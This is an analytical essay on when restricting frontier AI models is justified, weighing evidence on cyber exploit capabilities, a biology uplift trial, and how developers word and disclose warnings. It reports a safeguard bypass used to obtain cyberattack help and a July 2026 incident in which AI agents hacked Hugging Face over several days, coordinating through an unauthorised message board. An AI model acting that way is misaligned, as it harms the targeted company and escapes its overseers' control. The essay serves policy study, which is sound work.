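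A better order could still have gone out on the evening of 12 June. In its public part, officials would have described the danger in general terms, such as a bypass that might let foreign users get help with serious cyberattacks, and said how confident they were. A confidential annex would have given Anthropic the evidence. The order would have applied first to the functions affected by the bypass and exempted Mythos 5 users whom the government had already vetted. If Anthropic couldn't separate those functions quickly, the department could still have suspended all of Fable for a few days.

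The order would also have expired after, say, seven days unless the department renewed it with new findings. During that week, CAISI would have tested the bypass on Fable and comparable models, using harder problems than those in Amazon's report. Experts with security clearances from outside the government and Anthropic would have reviewed the results. If weaker models had done just as well, the department would have lifted the order or explained why Fable was still a special case. Otherwise, it would have given Anthropic a standard for its fix to meet, such as blocking the technique in 99% of attempts and allowing no serious help in the rest. Anthropic would have been able to appeal to someone other than Lutnick.

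The FRONTIER Act, introduced about six weeks after the order, contains several of these elements, but its 45-day provisional orders could have kept Fable offline for just as long. The larger change is that the Secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A bypass that revealed minor flaws seems unlikely to meet that test, unless the unpublished evidence is much more serious than anything Anthropic has described.

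## What evidence shows that a restriction is necessary

Nobody outside the dispute over Fable 5 could check whether the order was necessary, because the government's evaluation stayed secret. When the evidence is public, experts can test the four claims that must all be true for a restriction to be necessary.

| Test | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do the dangerous thing | Skilled testers trying hard to make it succeed, and failing |
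| Marginal risk | It makes the harm likelier or worse than existing tools do | People or systems without the model doing just as well |
| Effectiveness | The restriction prevents some of that added harm | Attackers getting the same capability elsewhere |
| Milder alternatives | No less burdensome measure would prevent as much | A lighter safeguard that holds up equally well |

An expert who is 80% sure of each of the four claims, assuming the ones above it are true, should be only 41% sure of all four. An expert can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion, though 41% may be enough to justify a measure that imposes little burden and guards against a huge loss. A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability is a good reason to run tests, but it doesn't establish even the first claim.

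### Measuring marginal risk

Ideally, researchers would give the same task to three groups: one with the model, one with existing tools such as search engines, and one with neither. Suppose 12% of the first group succeed, 10% of the second and 1% of the third.

The relevant comparison for a restriction is between the model and a search engine, because anyone who loses the model will still have the search engine. That gap is only 2 points, though people who want the restriction may quote the 11-point gap between using the model and using nothing. The group with no tools is still useful for showing how hard the task is and how much of the danger already exists without the model. Even a 2-point gap may not be negligible, since it means 20 more successes if 1,000 people try.

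Success rates also leave out time and money. A model adds danger if it does overnight what takes an expert a month, even if the expert succeeds just as often.

Researchers can compare AI systems by giving them the same task, tools and budget. Anthropic did this in June when it checked whether weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. Each new release can change the result, so a measurement of marginal risk goes out of date.

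### The case for withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to release it to the public. About 50 organisations got early access through Project Glasswing. The independent developer Simon Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

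Anthropic's main evidence concerned exploits, working attacks that take advantage of a flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

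Outsiders couldn't check most of the team's other findings because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admit that this makes some claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld reports, so that anyone can later confirm that Anthropic had written them by April. This prevents the company from inventing evidence afterwards, but sceptics still couldn't examine the reports at the time.

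According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that the model rated as high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were real. More than a third were either not real or less severe than rated, but 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the rating.

The best evidence of capability came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that doesn't sell the model. AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do so. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But AISI had given the model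 access to the network, which had no active defenders, and didn't penalise it for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The most widely quoted number comes from Mozilla. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, reproduced its announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes. This was not a controlled experiment, so part of the difference may come from how hard Mozilla's engineers searched. But the earlier search had presumably removed some of the easier flaws.

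SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official advisory credited Claude with only three catalogued vulnerabilities, which suggests that many of the 271 were minor. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of them. Even if that is true, there are few such researchers, whereas anyone with access to a model can run many copies at once.

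### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Within days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort tried to reproduce Anthropic's showcase findings with small, cheap models, as he reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the result. He gave eight models the piece of code that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight spotted it. They did less well on a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. One model reconstructed the whole attack, while another classed the code as robust.

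Mythos Preview had found these flaws without being told where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the small models got detailed context and hints. A more serious problem is that one of them still reported a vulnerability when a critic gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then tried the repaired code on his other models, and only one correctly classified it as safe every time. The eight successes are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because a model that reports a flaw whether or not there is one hasn't really found anything. Fort acknowledges these limits but replies that a good system narrows the search before the model sees the code and filters out false alarms afterwards.

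The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second attempt, in which the firm Vidoc Security used larger public models and an open coding agent. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

Neither attempt tested whether public models could build complete working exploits, the task on which Mythos Preview had the clearest lead. In ExploitBench, an academic benchmark, a model is given a known flaw in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser and must use it to take control. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview took full control with 21 of 41 flaws, while no other model did so with any under the same conditions. One other model succeeded with two flaws when it used its developer's private tools. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which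 ran the Claude models itself, but the academics who created the benchmark verified the results.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the FreeBSD flaw | Found it in the full code | 8 of 8 small models, given the relevant code |
| Taking full control of Chrome's engine | 21 of 41 flaws | None under the same conditions |
| Exploiting flaws in a wider range of software | 157 of 898 tasks | Opus 4.6: 15 |
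| Taking over AISI's simulated network | 3 of 10 attempts | Opus 4.6: none |

Fort argues that defenders can manage without Mythos because most of them need to find and repair flaws and seldom need a complete exploit. If he is right, that is also a reason to withhold it, because the restriction hurts defenders little and denies attackers help with complete exploits, which public models build badly. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) supports his claim about defenders, reporting that AISLE discovered six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The security professionals who protested in June that they were losing an important tool therefore have a harder argument to make than it first appears. If other tools can do everything the withheld model does, it adds no danger, but losing it doesn't hurt defenders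 much either.

Other critics suspected a commercial motive. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. A shortage would explain the company's timing, but it wouldn't change AISI's results.

### When a rival caught up

Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. At the end of April, about three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had taken over the same simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

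AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. If both had the same underlying success rate, near the 45% they averaged here, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in about a quarter of such comparisons. However, Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

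These results support the claim that the capability was real, since two companies had reached it independently. Their effect on marginal risk depends on what attackers could use. OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave a less restricted version only to vetted defenders. A Mythos Preview without safeguards would still have given attackers something new if OpenAI's safeguards held, but would have added much less if they were easy to bypass. After April, Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview therefore depended partly on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

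OpenAI had also shown a milder alternative. Anthropic replied on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 with new safeguards 18 days later. Anthropic may simply have finished the work, since it had said in May that it hoped to release a model of this class in the near future. But it's reasonable to ask what it learned in those 18 days that it could not have learned in April.

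Assessing models one at a time can also understate the benefit of restricting them all. Suppose existing tools lead to 100 successful attacks a year. Releasing either of two equivalent models without safeguards would raise this to 150, and releasing both would raise it to 155. Once one is out, the developer of the other can truthfully say that its model adds only five attacks, even though restricting both would have prevented 55. If a rival's model performs almost as well, the case for one company restraining itself is therefore weaker, but the case for a rule that binds both can be stronger.

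Such a rule would still lose its effect once anyone could download an equally capable model. AISI found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber skills comparable to those of a closed model released five months earlier. The institute warns that this gap doesn't predict how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

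### What the delay achieved

If a restriction only delays the spread of a capability, its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Anthropic says that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Repairs went more slowly, at least in open-source projects. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75 by 22 May. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. On these figures, Anthropic knew of as many as 1,282 unrepaired serious flaws.

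Anthropic points out that most of the reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. It also concedes that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck. A serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, cites the same low repair rate and Anthropic's refusal to release details as reasons for suspicion.

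Because repairs were slow, the delay had so far done less for open-source software than one would think from the headline number. The slow repairs would also have made it more dangerous to end the delay in May, since an attacker with the model could have rediscovered hundreds of unrepaired flaws. Having more people to write repairs, which is the kind of resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, would have made each month of delay more useful. Companies can repair their own code faster. Anthropic reports that its public model Opus 4.7 had helped repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because customers didn't have to wait for volunteers.

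Anthropic also loosened the restriction in stages. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access if they met the company's security requirements. A larger group from the start might have repaired more software, but each additional member gave attackers another possible route to the model.

On balance, the public evidence supports withholding the model for some weeks in April. AISI had confirmed the capability, and no other model had matched it at building exploits. The case for withholding it was weaker by June, because OpenAI had a comparable model on the market and Anthropic had better safeguards. A sceptic who accepted the original decision could have opposed its renewal without contradiction.

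### A null result in biology

The best public experiment on marginal risk in biology produced a much less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Everyone had internet access, so the experiment measured what AI adds to it, which is what matters for marginal risk.

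Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. The models had no safety classifiers, so filtering can't explain why the AI group did no better. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is evidence against inferring danger from written tests alone. AI models had outscored experts on biology benchmarks, but they often gave the participants wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Experts and superforecasters had overestimated how many participants would finish, predicting 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group. The result also fits Eric Xing's argument that having a design for a virus is far from having a working one.

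This result is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling only from 50% to about 40% after learning that the difference was not statistically significant. The same calculation for a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, lowers its chance from 50% to about 22%.

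The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small benefits are therefore likely and very large ones unlikely, at least for novices using those models.

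The trial doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same help, or how a newer model would perform. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. It therefore can't be cited to justify restricting a 2026 model or to prove that the model is safe.

Repeating the trial with each new model would help, but laboratory trials are slow. Two new models came out during the trial's eight weeks, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. If a government waits for such a trial before every restriction, it will always be judging a model that developers have already replaced. It could instead require a temporary safeguard, commission the trial and commit in advance to removing the safeguard if the result is reassuring.

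### Whether argument changes minds

Even good evidence may not persuade a sceptic if the disagreement is about something else. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, held an adversarial collaboration in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. It published the results in 2024.

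In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of experts in the field who were worried about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. A group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups exchanged arguments for weeks, but neither moved far towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether evaluators such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the institute estimated that one of the best questions would, on average, close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

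80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Much of their disagreement with the worried group was therefore about how fast things would happen, and an official can't resolve that by demonstrating what a model does today.

The institute had chosen participants who disagreed strongly, so ordinary experts may be easier to persuade. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the results as showing the limits of the method. The results also show why it's a mistake to defend a restriction with a forecast of extinction when a smaller claim would be enough. A sceptic who puts the probability of extinction at 0.12% can still accept that a model writes working exploits, because AISI and academic researchers can show her the evidence.

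### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave experts an actual event to consider instead of an argument. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

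In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and wrote that it might be the last. Her surprise is informative because she investigates dangerous AI behaviour professionally, but she is hardly a typical sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are better examples of sceptics, proposed new rules after the attack but still held that a rogue agent is not catastrophic in itself. The attack changed which measures they supported more than it changed what they expect to happen.

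It is not known how many other experts reacted in the same way. AI Impacts collected its latest answers before the attack and the Cybernews poll came after it, but the two surveys used different questions and respondents, so comparing them would not reveal the attack's effect. Measuring that effect would require asking the same experts the same questions before and after the attack, which none of the surveys discussed here did.

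The four tests help explain why the attack did not end the argument. It demonstrated capability more conclusively than any simulation could, because the victim was a real company, but it is weaker evidence for any particular restriction. For instance, a rule that only delayed public release would not have prevented it. An expert could be alarmed by the attack and still prefer stronger test environments to a pause in training.

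To choose between those remedies, officials would need to know what caused the agents' behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned repairs would address the cause. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A government could therefore order a short pause based on those facts, then use the full findings to decide whether to extend it.

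## How warnings are worded, disclosed and remembered

Developers often have to announce a safeguard before anyone has finished measuring the danger. Whether experts believe the announcement depends partly on how the developer describes its uncertainty, how much evidence it publishes, and what happened after earlier warnings.

### "We cannot rule it out"

Under the "cannot rule out" standard, a developer adds a safeguard because its tests haven't shown that a dangerous capability is absent. Anthropic's rules worked this way in 2025. According to its *Activating ASL-3 protections*, stronger protections applied to any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company hadn't yet shown to be far enough below it.

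Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under these stronger protections, in May 2025. The threshold for them was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it switched the protections on anyway, partly to practise before it needed them, and said it might remove them later. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky.

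OpenAI's equivalent rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, have two main levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a user's behalf, as High in biology. It conceded in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It used the same words about its next flagship model in *GPT-5*.

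OpenAI's wording about GPT-6 Astra changed within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did.

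| Date | Model | What the developer claimed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | It couldn't rule out that the model needed stronger protections | Whether the model had crossed the threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | It was treating the model as High to be cautious | How much evidence it had, short of "definitive" |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level | How likely that level was |
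| 1 September 2026 | Astra | The model met the Critical threshold | How many kinds of system it could break into |

Semafor's headline *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) made the second of these claims stronger by dropping the uncertainty, although the article itself says "might raise". A reader could also make the opposite mistake and take "no definitive evidence" to mean no evidence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision without claiming certainty, writing on X that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). NTI's *Risky Business*, from a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the same caution to other developers.

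Sceptics have a better objection, that "cannot rule out" conveys very little. The phrase is true whether the chance of danger is 2% or 60%. A developer with poor tests can't rule anything out, so the phrase may reflect weak testing more than a strong model. The problem doesn't always go away with time. Anthropic found that testing takes longer as a model approaches a threshold, and AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* reports that the company later described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds.

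A company's claim to have ruled something out can be hard to check. Anthropic said that Opus 4 did not need its next level of protection, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company's policy at the time didn't publicly define ASL-4, so outsiders couldn't tell what it had ruled out.

OpenAI's September claim about Astra was easier to examine because it came with results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

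These results are impressive, but one way of meeting the threshold requires exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described only a few. The other way requires complete, novel attacks on hardened targets, and OpenAI gave no example of one. It promised more detail at launch. A sceptic could accept every published result and still ask what else the company had counted towards the threshold.

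The wording also matters to users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, and that tasks running through OpenAI's API will then stop. A programmer who loses a night's work this way will want to know whether the chance of danger was closer to 2% or 60%.

### What happens to trust when people admit uncertainty

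Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested the effect on trust, with 4,249 participants in total. In the first, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and some also read a sentence stating that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

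| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to either kind of trust, but the vague sentence lowered both. Across all four experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the number, but by much less than the vague sentence did. The team then added a range to the unemployment rate in a live BBC News article. Among 1,531 readers, the range had no detectable effect on trust. Another experiment used migration figures, because people disagree strongly about migration. Participants who disliked immigration trusted the figures less in general, but the admission of uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

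Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also tested a forecast, which is closer to an AI warning. British participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and some also saw a range from 371 to 1,081. Even this wide range didn't significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. Admitting uncertainty didn't raise trust in either study.

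Disclosing uncertainty may protect trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), participants read either a confident or an uncertain announcement about a vaccine, then learned that it worked less well than announced. According to the summary in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among people who had read the uncertain version.

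"Cannot rule out" resembles the vague sentence more than the range, but none of these experiments tested that phrase. Their participants were also members of the public reading about unemployment or disease, not security engineers reading about AI. Experts may be more forgiving of uncertainty, or more annoyed when a developer doesn't quantify it. The experiments used figures based on data, whereas a developer's range would often be a judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor would ask where it came from. A developer could answer by explaining how its testers reached the range and where they disagreed. Disclosing disagreement could put readers off, since Gretton and Mastroianni find that audiences often react badly to it. But they also cite a study in which reports of a stronger consensus reduced support for environmental policy among people who distrusted scientists, possibly because the consensus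 looked like collusion.

Another worry is that precautions themselves frighten people, who may take them as evidence that the danger is real. Researchers have studied this with mobile phones, whose radiation has no established health risks. According to *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, a 2020 review found that precautionary advice slightly increased the perceived risk of phones and phone masts but had inconsistent effects on trust.

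In *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 2,169 people in Germany and Greece. Simple advice on reducing exposure did not lower trust in the authorities or make people more worried, though they saw more risk in using a phone without precautions. Some participants also read an explanation of how precaution differs from preventing a known harm. The explanation didn't help, and it raised perceived risk compared with basic information alone. Adding "this is only a precaution" to an AI warning may therefore do little good.

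A more useful announcement would give an estimate of the risk, the reasons for it and a date for a decision. For instance, a developer might estimate a 10 to 30% chance that its model substantially helps novices, explain that the model plans experiments unusually well but often gets laboratory details wrong, and promise to decide on the safeguards by 1 December. Experts could still disagree, but they would have a specific estimate and its reasoning to challenge.

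### Showing evidence without helping attackers

Sceptical experts will also ask for the evidence behind the number, and some of it could help an attacker. A developer or government has roughly three options, which it can combine.

| Form of disclosure | What a sceptic can check | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence withheld | Only the claim and the record of whoever makes it | That a danger exists, and roughly where to look |
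| Redacted report | The methods and results that remain, and whether they support the conclusion | Anything the remaining text gives away |
| Confidential review | Who the reviewers are, who chose them and what they concluded | Little from the verdict, but much more if a reviewer leaks the evidence or is hacked |

Withholding everything is sometimes reasonable. When Anthropic activated its protections in 2025, it didn't publish details of the weapons scenarios it considered most likely, because doing so might have encouraged attempts. But sceptics can't tell a good secret reason from a bad one, which was the problem with the unpublished evidence behind the Fable 5 order. They can't check secret safeguards either. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 release, calls a claim to have met the company's security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

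Secrecy does less damage to credibility if it has an end date. Astra used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Once they have repaired the flaws, OpenAI could publish the details with much less risk. Anthropic prepared for later disclosure with Mythos Preview by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of its unreleased reports. Evidence that contains a recipe for a pathogen may have to stay secret indefinitely, because people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be fixed with a software update.

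Redaction lets outsiders check part of the argument. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to publish key materials about its evaluations "with sensitive information removed". A sceptic will want to know what kind of information that is. Withholding a dangerous recipe protects the public, whereas withholding a training method may protect only the company's lead over competitors. Anthropic gave the latter reason for its redactions in METR's study. Labelling each redaction with its reason would reveal little to an attacker. It would also help if an outsider who had read the full text said whether the redactions affected the conclusion, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

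Confidential review can cover evidence that no redacted report could include. A dispute over bird flu research shows how this might work. In 2011 two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board read both papers in confidence and in December advised the journals to leave out the details. The following March, after reading revised versions and hearing more evidence, it voted unanimously to support publishing one paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other. Both then appeared in full. Outsiders hadn't seen all the board's evidence, but they could tell that it had changed its mind and that a third of its members still opposed publishing one of the papers.

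AI companies could copy this by publishing their reviewers' votes and dissents. They could also include a reviewer who had publicly doubted the danger, because a sceptic would learn more from that person's agreement than from that of someone already worried. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra. These testers could examine far more than the public could, but OpenAI had selected at least some of them, so an expert who distrusts the company might also distrust its selection.

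### GPT-2 as a false alarm

People's memories of earlier warnings also make new ones harder to accept. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released a small version of the model, but withheld the largest. It feared that people would use the model to produce spam and propaganda and to impersonate others online. The company called the decision an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. Wired's headline called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public", which was a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

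Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued for releasing the model. He said people had learned to distrust doctored photographs because everyone knew about Photoshop, and thought they could learn to distrust generated text too.

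OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the largest model, which they estimated took about $50,000 of computing power. OpenAI released the original on 5 November. By then, its partners had found that readers rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.07 for a much smaller version. They had also found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

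The best evidence against OpenAI's fear is that anyone could download the graduates' copy of the model for more than ten weeks, and no wave of abuse followed. But ten weeks is a short time, and OpenAI was arguably right about the kind of danger, even if it was too early to worry about it with this model. In May 2024 the company reported stopping five covert influence campaigns that had used its later models, though none had gained a meaningful audience. Critics still cite a simpler version of the story, in which a company called a harmless model too dangerous to release.

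OpenAI could have made that version of the story harder to tell by saying beforehand how much misuse it expected if its fear was justified. It set a date for discussing its decision again and kept to it, but without that forecast, the lack of misuse couldn't settle the argument.

### What tornado warnings show about crying wolf

Nobody has measured how false alarms about AI affect experts, but meteorologists have a long record of false alarms about tornadoes. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates, allowing for other differences. They estimated that a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. This fits the long-standing concern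 that people stop taking shelter after too many false warnings.

JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) found less cause for concern. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with official records. A county's actual rate of false alarms didn't predict whether people said they would protect themselves, and residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Lim and colleagues could ask people directly, whereas Simmons and Sutter had to infer why more people died. But Simmons and Sutter counted real deaths and injuries, while what people say in a survey may differ from what they do during a real warning.

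A third study, by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), suggests a remedy. Participants decided each simulated night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes wrong. A slightly lower rate of false alarms did not significantly improve their decisions or make them follow the advice more often. They decided better and followed the advice more often when they were given the probability of freezing. Someone who hears "30% chance of ice" and wakes to a dry road has no reason to feel misled. This is another reason to include a probability in an AI warning.

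These findings apply only loosely to AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within about an hour, and people receive many of them from the same agency. It may take years to learn whether an AI warning was right. Experts may also hold one laboratory's false alarm against another, since they remember OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 when Anthropic warns them about Claude.

### When a precaution works

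Unlike a tornado warning, an AI safeguard is supposed to prevent the harm itself, so its success can look like a false alarm. The year-2000 computer problem is the classic case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers expected them to read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. The US Commerce Department put the American cost of dealing with the problem at about 100 billion dollars. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

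A quiet New Year doesn't show that the danger was trivial. Suppose an observer thought the danger equally likely to be serious or trivial. She gave a quiet New Year a 90% chance if the danger was serious and engineers had repaired the systems, and a 99% chance if it was trivial. The quiet New Year should lower her belief in a serious danger only from 50% to 48%.

She would learn much more from systems that nobody had repaired. If she thought they had only a 20% chance of running without trouble under a serious danger, and they did run without trouble, her belief that the danger was serious should fall to 17%. The economist John Quiggin argued along these lines in 2005, concluding that much of the spending was wasteful because countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare also had few problems.

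He has a point about the most expensive programmes, but the comparison is imperfect because countries that spent little still received corrected software from international suppliers, and some depended less on computers. Other evidence shows the fault was real. When the carmaker Chrysler tested one of its factories by setting the clocks forward, the security system shut down and nobody could get out. In Sheffield, engineers missed a hospital computer, which then miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The evidence supports repairing important systems, but it doesn't show that every organisation needed to spend what it did.

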